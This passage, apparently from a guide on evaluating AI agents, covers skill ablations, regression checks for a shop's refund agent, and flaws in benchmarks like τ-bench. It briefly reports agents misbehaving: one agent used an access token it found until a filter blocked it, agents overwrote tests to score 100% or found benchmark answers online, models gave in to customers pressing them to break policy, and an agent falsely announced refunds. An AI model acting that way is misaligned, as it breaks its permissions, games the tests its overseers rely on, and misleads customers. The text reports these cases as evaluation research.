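In *Signal or Noise?*, Yang and Fan (2026) ran a length-matched control like the one described above. They chose 31 public web-development skills, matched them to 50 projects with 20 tasks each, and ran four models three times per condition. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, in the share of tasks solved within two attempts.

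| Model | Total effect | Length effect | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −4.2 | −3.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | −2.3 | −3.5 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | −1.3 | −0.2 | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −2.0 | −0.6 | −1.4 |

Yang and Fan conclude that extra length distracts Sonnet and Qwen, while the skills' content misleads GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek. The evidence for distraction is stronger, because the effect of length was statistically significant for both models. The losses attributed to content were only slightly more than a point, and Sonnet's overall score varied by about 4 points between repeats of the same condition.

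The losses were largest on easy tasks. In one, Sonnet had to build a form for a blog, and its first attempt failed because the heading and the button had the same text. Without a skill, it relabeled the button "Submit" and passed. With a skill instructing it to make labels restate the action, it chose "Create Blog Post", which still contained the heading's text, and failed again.

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favorable results. Its 87 tasks span eight fields, from finance to natural science, and each comes with skills that experts selected for it. Across 18 combinations of model and harness, the skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. But when three of the agents wrote their own skills first, they scored 8 to 12 points lower than with no skills.

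### Why the results differ

| | *SkillsBench* | *SWE-Skills-Bench* | *Signal or Noise?* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Specialist work in eight fields | Software tasks written from the skills | Web development |
| How the agent got the skill | Found it in a folder | A command loaded it at the start | In the prompt throughout |
| Average change | +16.6 points | +0.3 points | −1.3 to −4.2 points |

Part of the difference comes from how researchers chose the tasks. *SkillsBench* rejected tasks on which the conditions produced no measurable difference. This is reasonable for a benchmark meant to compare skills, but it removes the cases in which a skill does nothing. The reported average therefore applies to well-matched skills on tasks where skills affect the results, and it doesn't show what a developer should expect from an off-the-shelf skill.

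The agents in *SWE-Skills-Bench* also started with a much higher score, which left less room to improve. The normalized gain allows for this by dividing the improvement by the largest one possible:

g = (with − without) / (100% − without)

On the software tasks in *SkillsBench*, the pass rate rose from 37.6% to 49.2% with skills, a normalized gain of 19% (the share of the possible improvement achieved). The normalized gain in *SWE-Skills-Bench* was about 1.5%. The two benchmarks score runs differently, so the comparison is rough, but a lack of room for improvement clearly isn't the main reason for the smaller gain in *SWE-Skills-Bench*.

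A skill's benefit depends more on whether the agent already knew what it teaches. In *SkillsBench*, skills added 28.8 points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering, which models have seen far more of in training. Han and colleagues describe a clear case with a skill for the testing tool Vitest. Codex with GPT-5.4-mini installed the testing software it needed in only four of ten tasks without the skill but in all ten with it, and its score rose by 41 points. The other three combinations of agent and model nearly always installed the software anyway and showed no reliable gain.

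*SkillsBench* has no length-matched control and acknowledges that part of the gain could come from having more text. In *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested random rules alongside rules chosen by experts, on a set of coding tasks selected to separate better setups from worse ones. Both raised success by exactly 13.8 points. Without the random rules for comparison, the gain would have been credited to the experts' choices.

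All three skill studies also gave the agent a suitable skill for each task. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) notes that agents in real use choose from whatever skills are installed. Its planned comparison includes that situation, but only the design has been published so far.

### Prompt advice and whether it transfers

Advice on writing prompts needs the same testing. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) mentions two common recommendations, to keep a CLAUDE.md file under about 300 lines and to put instructions near the end of a long prompt. It found no earlier study that had tested either by changing one feature at a time.

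In *When "Better" Prompts Hurt*, Commey (2026) tested the effect of adding general good-practice rules to a prompt that already works. The additions were a short system message about following instructions and a list of rules, such as leaving out preamble and citing sources. The table shows pass rates for Llama 3 8B, a small 2024 model, on 50 test cases.

| Test cases | Original prompt | System message added | Rules added | Both added |
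|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting data (20) | 100% | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| Answering from documents (15) | 93.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80% |
| Following instructions (15) | 53.3% | 53.3% | 53.3% | 66.7% |

The "better" prompt improved results on one kind of task and worsened them on two others. But each change was only two test cases, and the five repeats add no information because they all gave identical output. Commey presents the results as proof that generic advice can do harm, not as an estimate of how often it does.

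The table shows that the pass rate on questions about documents fell only when both additions were present, although Commey blames the rules for the losses. A developer who tested each addition separately on the original prompt would have thought both were harmless, while one who removed each separately from the full prompt would have blamed each for the whole loss. It's best to run an ablation on the configuration that customers will use, and to test suspicious combinations as well as single parts.

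The same advice can also affect models differently. Commey's additions left a second model, Qwen 2.5 7B, at 100% on data extraction. In Yang and Fan's study, one database skill raised Sonnet's score by 33 points but lowered DeepSeek's and Qwen's by 22 each. Across all their skill-project pairs, a skill's effect on one model was almost uncorrelated with its effect on another (−0.08 to +0.12). Han and colleagues found correlations between −0.11 and 0.21.

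These correlations don't prove that most skills have opposite effects on different models. If a skill does little for any model, its measured effects are mostly noise, which wouldn't correlate between models either. The Vitest case is better evidence because the transcripts show what one agent lacked and the others had. Either way, a developer can't assume that a tip proven to help one model will help another.

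Two studies offer some support for writing rules as prohibitions rather than positive instructions. In *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, every rule that helped on its own was a prohibition, such as not refactoring unrelated code, and every rule that hurt was a positive instruction. Yang and Fan removed sections from skills that had helped and found that the prohibitions contributed most, at 3.1 points, but they tested only five skill-project pairs and the interval ran from −3.3 to +9.8. Code examples raised DeepSeek's score by 8.3 points and lowered Sonnet's by 15.3.

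### Whether developers should drop these files

Some developers may conclude from these studies that they should delete their context files and skills. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. Context files and skills don't raise the average success rate.
2. If the average doesn't rise, no particular file is worth keeping.
3. The success rate covers everything a developer wants from a file.
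4. Every file costs time and money.
5. Developers should therefore delete them.

The claim about averages holds up fairly well for context files and for public skills in ordinary software work, although a gain of a few points is still possible. It does not hold for specialist tasks with well-matched skills.

An average effect near zero can include large effects in both directions. The effects of the Viper skill and the asynchronous programming skill nearly cancel out, but a developer would want to keep one and delete the other. The average is a reason to doubt an untested file, but it isn't enough to judge a file that someone has tested.

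The argument's weakest assumption is that the success rate measures everything that matters. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a rule in CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md could make agents follow a house style. In four open-source projects, they asked agents to add a feature and package its output in a form that the existing code didn't use. Without the rule, none of 120 attempts produced a working feature with output in the requested form. With it, 117 of 120 did. The functional tests accepted either form, so an ablation that counted only passed tests would have missed the rule's main effect.

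In the same study, when all the existing code used one style, the agents copied it in 359 of 360 trials without any instruction, so a rule that repeats what the code already shows is probably redundant. A rule is needed when new code should differ from the old, and it should state that it takes priority. Rules that did so succeeded in 59 of 60 trials, compared with 38 of 60 for an example of the desired code.

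Instructions can also be used to prevent forbidden actions. A pass rate can miss this effect, since an agent may complete its task by breaking a rule. In all five runs without the rules file, one agent Dhuri tested used an access token it had found in the project. In five runs with the file, the agent tried to use a token once, but a filter outside the model blocked it before it reached the service. Five runs are too few to show how well such a rule works.

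As for cost, the evidence mostly supports the argument, apart from files that save the agent slow or pointless steps.

The studies suggest that developers shouldn't assume a file helps, and that they should remove overviews written by a model first. Gloaguen and colleagues advise keeping only human-written instructions that the project's other documents don't already contain. The shop's refund policy is a different kind of file, because it contains a 30-day limit that a model couldn't guess or find by exploring code. But the limit is also in the system prompt, so the shop may not need it in both places.

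### Testing one line of the refund agent's prompt

The last line of the shop's system prompt is "Never announce a refund that has not gone through." The agent sometimes breaks this rule, so the shop might wonder whether the line has any effect. The shop can compare three versions of the prompt: one with the line, one without it, and one that replaces it with an irrelevant sentence, also nine words long, "The shop opened its first store in March 1998."

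The tasks have to give the agent a chance to break the rule. Suppose the shop writes 20 tasks in which the payment service fails before the refund goes through. It also writes 20 ordinary refund tasks to check that the line doesn't stop the agent from announcing real refunds. Running each of the 40 tasks five times with each of the three versions takes 600 trials. Code checks the database, and an LLM judge checks whether the reply announces a refund.

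| Version | False announcements when payments fail | Ordinary refunds made and announced |
|---|---|---|
| With the line | 12 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Without the line | 31 of 100 | 96 of 100 |
| With the irrelevant sentence | 29 of 100 | 95 of 100 |

The line prevents 19 false announcements in 100 trials. The irrelevant sentence prevents only 2, so the line's content accounts for preventing the other 17. The agent does better with the line than without it on 11 of the 20 payment-failure tasks, worse on 2 and the same on 7 (sign test, p = 0.02). The results for ordinary refunds show no sign of harm.

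The shop could easily have missed this benefit. If payments fail for 2% of real requests, the line raises overall success by about 0.4 points, which is far too little to notice in a random sample of a few hundred requests. At 200 requests a day, the line still saves about five customers a week from waiting for money that isn't coming.

So the shop should keep the line but not rely on it, since the agent still makes a false announcement in 12% of these trials. The harness could check the refunds table before sending any reply that announces a refund. With that check in place, the shop can repeat the ablation to see whether the line is still necessary, as it may not be.

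The line also overlaps with the refund tool's note that a second call must confirm each draft. If either alone were enough to prevent a false announcement, removing them one at a time would make both look useless. Before deleting two parts that each seem to do nothing, the shop should run the tasks without either.

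## Whether a change has broken what used to work

An edit that fixes one problem can cause another. If the shop shortens its system prompt, upgrades the model or updates the harness, it has to check whether the refund agent still handles everything it handled before. Software engineers call it a regression when a change breaks something that used to work.

### Regression, noise and drift

In most ordinary software, a test that starts failing after an edit indicates a regression. But an agent can fail a task by chance, so a regression has to mean a drop in the agent's probability of success. Suppose the refund agent succeeds 98% of the time on each of 30 tasks, and the shop runs each task three times. All 90 trials will pass only 16% of the time. A rule that blocks every release with a failed trial would therefore block about five out of six harmless changes.

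Scores can also fall when the team has changed nothing, a problem developers call drift. Customers may start sending different requests, perhaps because the shop now sells furniture. The vendor may update the model or the software that serves it, or the payment company may change the format of its replies.

To tell regression from drift, the shop has to rerun the old configuration alongside the new one. Comparing the new version with a score saved last month would mix up the two.

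| What the shop finds | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The new version scores lower than the old one today, and again on a rerun | Regression |
| The gap disappears on a rerun | Noise |
| The old version, unchanged, scores lower than it did last month | Drift in the model, its servers or the tools |
| Both versions do as well as ever on the saved tasks, but more real requests fail | Drift in the requests, or conditions that the tasks leave out |

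An LLM judge's grading can also change over time. Developers can check for this by having the judge grade last month's transcripts again. If it now fails many that it used to pass, the judge has changed, and a drop in the agent's scores may not mean that the agent has changed.

### Capability suites and regression suites

Anthropic recommends keeping two sets of tasks. A capability suite contains tasks the agent mostly fails, which leaves room for improvement. A regression suite contains tasks the agent already handles, so its pass rate should stay near 100%. Once the agent reliably passes a capability task, the task moves to the regression suite.

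Ten passes in a row are not enough evidence to move a task into the regression suite. An agent with an 80% success rate on a task will pass ten trials in a row 11% of the time, so out of 20 such tasks, about two would move by luck. They would then fail occasionally in the regression suite, and someone would waste time looking for a change that broke them. Developers can avoid most of this by running ten new trials before they move a task.

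As tasks graduate from the capability suite, developers need to add harder ones, because a suite that the agent always passes can't show improvement. According to Anthropic, the code-review company Qodo was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's tests allowed only one attempt at a piece of code and missed the model's gains on longer tasks. Qodo then built new tests for longer tasks.

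### A release check for the refund agent

Suppose the shop has shortened its system prompt and wants to release the new version. It first gives the whole configuration a version number and stores that number with every transcript. The configuration includes the prompt, model, settings, tools, refund policy, skill and harness. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* would add the agent's access rights and the platform that hosts the model. The tests and graders also need version numbers, since a new judge can change the score.

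Developers who use someone else's harness should also stop it from updating itself. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that most command-line coding agents install new versions automatically or press users to do so.

The shop then runs a small regression suite, as it does after every edit. The suite could be the 30 tasks, run three times each and graded by code. Because some trials can fail by chance, the shop might block the change only if at least five of the 90 fail.

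| New version's true success rate | Chance that the check blocks it |
|---|---|
| 98%, as before | 3.5% |
| 95% | 47% |
| 90% | 95% |

This rule catches large losses but misses about half of three-point losses. A task can also stop working without the total number of failures exceeding the limit, because three failures of the kettle task and one elsewhere are still within it. At a 98% success rate, the chance that any of the 30 tasks fails at least twice in its three trials is also about 3.5%, so two failures of the same task are a good reason to stop and read the transcripts. A payment over the permitted amount should block the change even if it happens only once.

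Before the release, the shop runs a larger suite that includes the stress tests and compares the old and new versions task by task. It should decide beforehand how large a loss it could accept, then check that the confidence interval rules out anything worse, as in an equivalence test. If it runs 300 tasks once with each version, and the new version fixes nine tasks and breaks nine, the interval is 0 plus or minus 2.8 points, so the shop can rule out a five-point loss but not a two-point one.

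Next, the shop sends a tenth of its requests, 20 a day or 140 a week, to the new version and keeps the old one ready in case it has to switch back. In a week, a fault that affects 5% of requests is almost certain to occur, and one that affects 1% has a 75% chance of occurring. A week is far too short to detect a drop in the success rate from 98% to 97%.

Developers also have to find faults that appear in live use. A program can compare every refund the agent announces with the refunds table, but customers' requests don't come with labeled right answers. Anthropic warns that complaints are sparse, come mostly from people with severe problems and rarely explain what went wrong, so someone should also read a sample of transcripts each week. Developers then add each new failure as a task to one of the two suites.

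### Tools for running these checks

GitHub released a public preview of Copilot Evals in November 2026. The tool compares a customized coding agent's behavior before and after a change, according to AI in Testing Daily's *Evaluating Autonomous Agents with GitHub Copilot Evals, Adaptive Code Review* (2026). A developer types `/eval` or asks in ordinary language, and the tool writes the evals. The developer approves each run, and an engine called Vally runs the tests on the developer's computer.

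Microsoft's reference pages for Vally list commands for comparing results and running experiments with several variants, as well as scoring by pass@k and pass^k. Microsoft's *Run Your First Eval* explains that each run records the tokens, turns, tool calls, time and skills used. Developers can regrade the saved runs with a different grader without paying to rerun the agent, which would also let them check a judge for drift.

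Several other tools cover parts of the same work. The descriptions in the table come from Anthropic, except the one for the Microsoft 365 tool, which Microsoft (2026) announced in May.

| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| Harbor | Runs many trials of an agent in isolated containers, with a standard format for tasks and graders |
| Braintrust | Combines tests before release with monitoring afterwards, and keeps track of experiments |
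| LangSmith | Records transcripts, manages test sets and runs evals; works closely with the LangChain framework |
| Langfuse | Does much the same as open-source software that a company can run on its own servers |
| Phoenix, from Arize | Records and debugs transcripts and runs evals; open source |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot Agent Evaluations | Tests agents from the command line and writes a scorecard for code reviews and automated release checks |

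None of them supplies the tasks needed to test a refund agent. Anthropic suggests picking one quickly and putting the effort into tasks and graders, and notes that some teams write their own scripts.

### Thirty-five releases of one harness

Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested what happens to an agent when only its harness changes. They ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, an open-source coding agent, with the same model on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice per task. The share of tasks solved showed no significant trend (p = 0.23), but the average number of tokens per task rose by over 70%, from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to 668,000 in the latest ones.

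The transcripts suggest two reasons. The text the harness sent at the start of each task had grown by about 8%, and newer releases took 18% more turns. The harness resends the whole conversation at every turn, so the longer starting text adds to the cost of every turn, including the extra ones.

In one project, version 0.1.5 came out a day after version 0.1.4 and solved the same 26% of tasks, but used 52% more tokens. The developers had rewritten the search tools and changed how the harness passed tool results to the model. Both changes passed all the project's automated tests, which checked whether the code worked but not how the agent behaved with it. A release check that recorded tokens per task would have shown the increase immediately.

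The evidence that quality went up and down between releases is weaker. Scores ranged from 23% to 39%, and Ben Sghaier and colleagues attribute this variation to the harness because the two runs of each release gave similar results. But the two runs disagreed on 12.3% of tasks, which implies a standard error of about 2.5 points for each release's score. Chance alone would then spread the scores of 35 equally good releases over about 10 points. Some of the 16-point range is probably real, but a difference between two neighboring releases is weak evidence that quality changed.

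Other comparisons also find larger differences in cost than in scores. Liu and Han cite a test of three production harnesses whose scores differed by at most 8 points, while the tokens used per solved task differed 40-fold.

Harness changes can still greatly affect success under particular conditions. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) compared two configurations of one harness while limiting the model's context to about 20,000 tokens. One configuration solved 43 of 169 tasks and the other solved 72. With a much higher limit, their results on the same benchmark were close. Ben Sghaier and colleagues similarly found that changes to context management, which controls what the model reads, were among those most often associated with worse results. The shop's harness drops old messages, so these findings are another reason to include long conversations in its regression suite.

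### What revisions do to skills

Developers revise their instructions as often as their code. In *Agent Skill Evolution*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the history of 3,159 public skills and compared the first and last versions of the 2,608 whose text had changed. Of these revisions, 55% added or removed a rule or a step in a procedure.

To measure the effect of a new rule in a skill, the researchers had a model write a request that called for the rule without mentioning it. They then ran the request with the old and new versions of the skill. For example, the maintainer of a skill for filing notes had added an instruction to read a project index first. With the old version, none of 80 answers from 16 models mentioned the index file, and with the new version 43 did. Across 300 such requests, new rules raised compliance by an average of 41 percentage points.

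Agents gained less than models that gave a single answer. Four agents worked on 80 tasks in a closed test environment, where code checked whether they had taken the action the rule required. For 36 of the tasks, the code also checked whether the final result was correct.

| Agent's model | Required action, old → new skill | Correct result, old → new skill |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 42% → 58% | 19% → 28% |
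| Qwen 3.5-27B | 42% → 62% | 16% → 31% |
| Devstral Small | 44% → 80% | 39% → 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62% → 81% | 67% → 69% |

All four agents followed the new rules more often, but the improvement in results was statistically significant only for Qwen 3.5-27B and Devstral. When the agents had to decide whether to open the skill, they kept about half of the gain in required actions. Every request here needed the relevant rule, so these results are compatible with the studies in which public skills made little difference on average.

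The study also gives some idea of where regressions come from. Six models applied a new rule 2 to 6 points more often to requests that didn't need it. Deleting a rule lowered compliance with it by 27 to 33 points, and even deleting duplicates lowered compliance by 12 points, though that figure comes from only 27 cases. Revisions that changed only explanations or examples hardly affected compliance with the rules they left alone. If the shop adds "check the delivery date before refunding", it should test a few requests where the date doesn't matter. It should also be more careful about deleting a rule than about rewriting the text around it.

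### When the vendor changes something

An agent can change even if nobody on the team edits a file. The three faults behind the Claude Code complaints also affected the Claude Agent SDK, a kit with the same harness that other companies use to build their own agents. An update to the kit may have made some of those agents worse.

New models also respond differently to the same instructions. Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 wrote noticeably more than the model before it. When GitHub added GPT-6.2 Sol to Copilot, the model found nearly twice as many real problems in code reviews as its predecessor, according to AI in Testing Daily. That is an improvement, but a team using it may suddenly have twice as many comments to deal with.

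These examples show that replacing a model can change an agent, but not how often or how much. They are much weaker evidence than the controlled test of 35 harness releases. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* assumes that an agent's risks shift when its model is updated.

Explicit rules seem to carry over fairly well to newer models in the same family. Wang and colleagues compared older and newer models and found no significant difference in how much a new rule improved compliance. Based on their data, a difference of more than about 8 points is unlikely. But they tested only single answers from models with reasoning switched off. An agent running on a newer model can also follow every rule and still choose a different tool than it did with the older one.

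The shop can request a specific model version, run an unchanged copy of its configuration on the same tasks every week, and treat a move to a new version as a release. Anthropic says that teams with evals can switch versions in days, while teams without them face weeks of testing.

### How a harmful prompt passed Anthropic's tests

Anthropic's internal tests missed a regression caused by a word limit it had added to Claude Code's system prompt. Engineers wrote the limit to shorten Opus 4.7's replies. They tested it for several weeks, found no regression in the evals they ran, and released it with the new model on April 16, 2026. They found a 3% drop in two models' scores only when they investigated complaints by removing lines from the prompt one at a time and running a broader set of evals. Anthropic removed the limit on April 20.

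The same ablation on the same broader set would have caught the problem before the release if the engineers had run it enough times. If the drop was 3 percentage points, they would have needed about four runs of each version on 500 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting it, based on Bjarnason and colleagues' figures for SWE-bench Verified. With only 50 similar tasks, they would have needed about 40 runs of each version.

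Anthropic hasn't said how large its eval was. When a company runs many evals, one of them may well fall by 3% by chance, but chance is a less likely explanation here because two models fell by the same amount. Anthropic also says that the line caused problems in combination with other changes to the prompt, so testing the line on an older prompt might have missed them.

The two earlier faults called for different tests.

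| Change, with dates | What the checks before release showed | What would have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, March 4 to April 7 | Slightly worse results and much shorter waits, which Anthropic accepted | A trial with a fraction of users, to learn which they preferred |
| Bug that kept discarding earlier reasoning, March 26 to April 10 | No problem in code reviews, automated tests or staff use | A task that resumes after a simulated hour's break and continues for several turns |
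| Word limit, April 16 to 20 | No regression in several weeks of evals | Removing the line and running the broader evals, for each model |

Only the last of these faults needed a better measurement of quality. In the first case, the evals had detected the loss, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind. In the second, ordinary code could have checked whether the earlier reasoning was still in the request to the model. Staff were slow to reproduce this bug because an unrelated display change hid it in most of their sessions.

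The faults affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like a general decline. Some users suspected that Anthropic had weakened the model on purpose. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, denied this in Fortune (2026). Anthropic has since promised to run evals for each model on every change to the system prompt, to have more of its staff use the public version, and to gradually release changes that might reduce quality.

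### Minimum reliability as a condition of release

A release check that only compares versions will accept a bad agent as long as it is no worse than the previous version. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft from September 2026, proposes fixed minimums, which it calls floors. For each agent, a bank would issue a document stating what the agent may do, how independently, in what setting and under which controls, along with the test results, an expiry date and a list of changes that would void the document. If the agent failed a safety floor, the bank couldn't issue the document, however good the agent's average performance.

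The draft sorts changes into those that void the document, those that require rerunning some tests, and those that don't matter. For the shop, a new model or a new tool that can issue gift cards might void it, while a new greeting might not matter. A claim also fails if a control is documented but missing from the running system. The shop could not claim that software enforces its 100-dollar limit, because only the prompt mentions the limit.

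A floor needs a number of trials as well as a percentage. For a floor of 99%, the shop could require the agent to handle 299 different over-limit requests without a failure. The shop would also need a floor for refunds that the agent should pay.

A fixed threshold can lead people to tune the agent to the test, perhaps without intending to. Suppose the minimum success rate is 95%, which an agent demonstrates by completing 59 trials without a failure. An agent whose true success rate is exactly 95% would pass by luck about 5% of the time. If the team tries ten rewordings of the prompt, none of them any better, and runs 59 new trials on each, the chance that at least one passes is 39%. If the team reuses the same 59 requests, it can also write the answer to each failed request into the prompt.

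At the draft's highest level of assurance, a qualified outside assessor runs the tests. This prevents a bank from assessing its own work, but the assessor would run the same tests as the bank, so it guards against tuning to the tests only if the assessor adds new cases. The shop can do something similar on a small scale by drawing new held-out requests for each attempt and counting the attempts.

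The objection justifies changing the test cases but not dropping minimums. Without a minimum, the shop would have to decide how many wrong payments it can accept after seeing the results, when the release is probably already late.

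## What public benchmarks can tell a developer

The shop has to run its own trials to find out whether its refund agent meets a minimum success rate. Public benchmarks, some of which test customer-service agents, offer free scores for dozens of models. Suppose a model scores 85% on one of these benchmarks. The shop can conclude that the model would handle about 85% of its refund requests correctly only if the benchmark's tasks resemble those requests, the grading is right, the benchmark's harness resembles the shop's, and the model behaves the same way in tests as in use.

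*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar chain of inference, from a score to a capability and from that capability to usefulness and safety in practice. It argues that any of these inferences can be wrong without affecting the score, so evaluators also have to read transcripts.

### How τ-bench works

Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, released τ-bench in June 2024 with tasks from an airline and an online store. In each task, the agent serves a simulated customer. It must follow a policy document and can use tools to read and change a database. When the conversation ends, code compares the database with the state it should be in.

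In τ-bench, the simulated customer words its messages differently each time, so several trials of one task produce different conversations that should all leave the database in the same state. A company needs an agent that succeeds for every customer with the same problem, and one successful conversation doesn't show that. τ-bench therefore reports pass^k, the probability that all k trials of a task succeed, as well as average success.

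Barres, one of the developers, dates the first successor, τ²-bench, to June 2025 and the second, τ³-bench, to March 2026. The scores in the table come from LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*, Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* (as of December 1, 2026) and Sierra's *τ-voice*.

| Tasks | Added in | What is new | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom | τ²-bench | The customer also has tools and has to help with the troubleshooting | 99.3% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
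| Banking | τ³-bench | The agent has to find the rules in 698 documents | 51.3% (Qwen3.8 Max) |
| Voice | τ³-bench | The customer speaks, interrupts and may call from a noisy café | 67% (xAI's Grok Voice) |

### Similar tasks

Even within this one family of benchmarks, a score in one domain doesn't reliably predict the score in another. GPT-5.2 was among the models that reached about 85% on the older tasks in text. On the banking tasks, it had the highest success rate at launch, but that was only about 25%, according to Sierra's *τ³-Bench*. When Sierra supplied the exact documents needed for each task, the success rate rose only to 40%, so finding them was only part of the difficulty.

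The refund agent has a two-page policy and three tools, so its work is more like the retail tasks than the banking ones. If the shop's rules grew to hundreds of pages, the retail score would become less relevant, even though the agent would still be handling refunds.

The best model for a developer depends on the customers as well as the tasks. Kirgis and colleagues looked at 13 airline tasks in which the simulated customer presses the agent to break the policy, and had an LLM judge count how often the agent gave in. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5 on the benchmark, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in. The ratio is only approximate because there were so few tasks. Still, a shop with many pushy customers would have good reason to prefer Gemini, despite the similar benchmark scores.

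Agents' scores can differ just as much between kinds of work outside customer service. *Agentic AI Evaluation That Matches Real Work* (Trent, 2026) reports that the sort of agent that scores about 82% on Terminal-Bench scores 25.2% on the command-line part of Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark covering 55 occupations.

### Errors in the answer key

For *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) checked every airline and retail task in τ-bench by hand. They found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, according to a summary by Rabanser and colleagues. In one of these tasks, a customer complains about a delayed flight but doesn't want to change or cancel it. The policy allows compensation only after a change or cancellation, but the answer key required the agent to send a $150 certificate, so an agent that followed the policy failed.

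The instructions to the simulated customer also left out necessary details in 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 retail tasks. For example, they might tell the customer to pay with "the credit card" when the account had two cards and the grader accepted only one.

Cuadron and colleagues estimate that errors limited airline scores to about 70%. A ceiling like this also narrows the gap between good agents' scores. If 30% of the tasks are impossible to pass, agents that pass 80% and 90% of the rest will score 56% and 63%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70.1% on τ²-bench's airline tasks before Anthropic's corrections, so it may already have been at that ceiling.

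The corrections also changed which model looked best. These are average scores over three runs of the airline tasks:

| Model | Original tasks | Corrected tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 45.3% | 78.9% |

GPT-5 moved from last place to first when the tasks were corrected, finishing 20 points ahead of Qwen3. The differences on the original tasks were small enough to be chance, but a developer who relied on those scores would have had no reason to consider GPT-5.

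Kirgis and colleagues audited the same airline tasks without knowing about most of this work and found errors in 25 of them: nine answers that contradicted the policy, eight ambiguous instructions, and eight faults in the database or grading. Removing those tasks raised the average pass^5 of 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%. On average, a model passed about 10 of the original 50 tasks in all five attempts, and nearly all of those were among the 25 tasks without errors.

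That audit was better suited to finding errors that lower scores than errors that raise them. Kirgis and colleagues began with tasks that almost every agent failed, then asked LLM judges whether the failed runs should have passed, so a faulty task that every agent passed would have been harder to notice.

Sierra has since corrected many of the tasks, using the work of Cuadron and colleagues and fixes from Anthropic and others, so the shop needs to know which version a score comes from. New tasks need checking too. A manual review of the 580 tasks in *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a version with emotional customers, found that 101 needed correction before release.

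### An agent that does nothing

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) drew up a checklist for agent benchmarks in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. It covers task validity (an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability being tested) and outcome validity (a passing grade means that the agent succeeded). Of ten popular benchmarks, seven had flaws in task validity and seven in outcome validity.

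An agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench. The tasks it passed ask for something the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database. An agent built on GPT-4o passed 35% of the airline tasks. On the retail tasks, the empty-response agent passed only 6%.

Repeating the trials doesn't help, because an agent that does nothing gets the same result on a task every time. Its pass^k would therefore be 38% for any k, well above the average pass^5 of the 13 models in Kirgis and colleagues' study.

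The later τ²-bench has the same weakness. *Veritas* (2026), a study of automatic graders, reports 24 airline tasks on which the benchmark's check can't distinguish a correct run from one in which the agent does nothing. (These are not the same 24 as the faulty tasks.) Correcting an answer key can add to the problem. Once the $150 certificate is removed from the answer, the agent in that task only has to look things up, so an agent that does nothing also leaves the database in the correct state.

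Zhu and colleagues found large errors in other benchmarks. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, an agent could overwrite the tests and score 100% without doing any of the work. In OSWorld, websites had changed since the benchmark's release, which broke 13 of the 46 browser tasks and lowered one agent's score on that section by 28 points. Grading errors can therefore raise or lower scores, so a developer can't correct for them by subtracting a fixed amount.

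### Saturation and contamination

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. On the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, LLM Stats lists two models at 99.3% and a third at 98.9%. The few remaining failures could as easily come from chance or faulty tasks as from the models. AIMS's *tau2-bench*, an entry in a Stanford database, lists the whole benchmark as saturated. The shop can still use τ²-bench to rule out a model that scores 60%, but not to choose among the top models.

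Contamination means that the test tasks or their answers have reached the agent. The most familiar route is training data, since models learn from the public web and many benchmarks are public. An agent can also find the answers during the test. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes a run in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a task's result in an online dataset and noted that the dataset was for benchmarking AI agents. Test material can also reach the agent through its harness. In December 2025, the Princeton leaderboard *TAU-bench Airline* removed an agent because its harness contained examples from the test.

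Both problems affect SWE-bench Verified, long the standard test for coding agents. Trent describes its leaderboard as crowded at the top in 2026. Its tasks come from public GitHub issues that programmers have fixed, so a newer model may have seen the solutions in training, and some agents found later versions of the code in the project's history during the test. Zhu and colleagues also cite research in which incorrect code passed the tests on 5.2% of the tasks, which made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong. Kirgis and colleagues cite a study in which the projects' maintainers would have rejected half of the solutions that passed the tests.

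The tests do catch agents that change nothing. In *Veritas*, unchanged code failed every time on 138 of 140 tasks. Researchers still use SWE-bench Verified for controlled comparisons, such as the study of 35 harness releases. Contamination matters less in these comparisons because the model and the tasks stay the same, but it can hide a difference if the model already knows the answers.

SWE-bench Verified, however, has become much less useful for ranking the best models. Artificial Analysis doesn't include it among the several dozen evaluations it lists. One of the coding benchmarks on that list, FrontierCode 2.0, keeps its 132 tasks private and grades whether a maintainer would accept the change. Private tasks are harder to leak, but it's also harder for outsiders to find errors in them like those in τ-bench.

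### The harness behind the score

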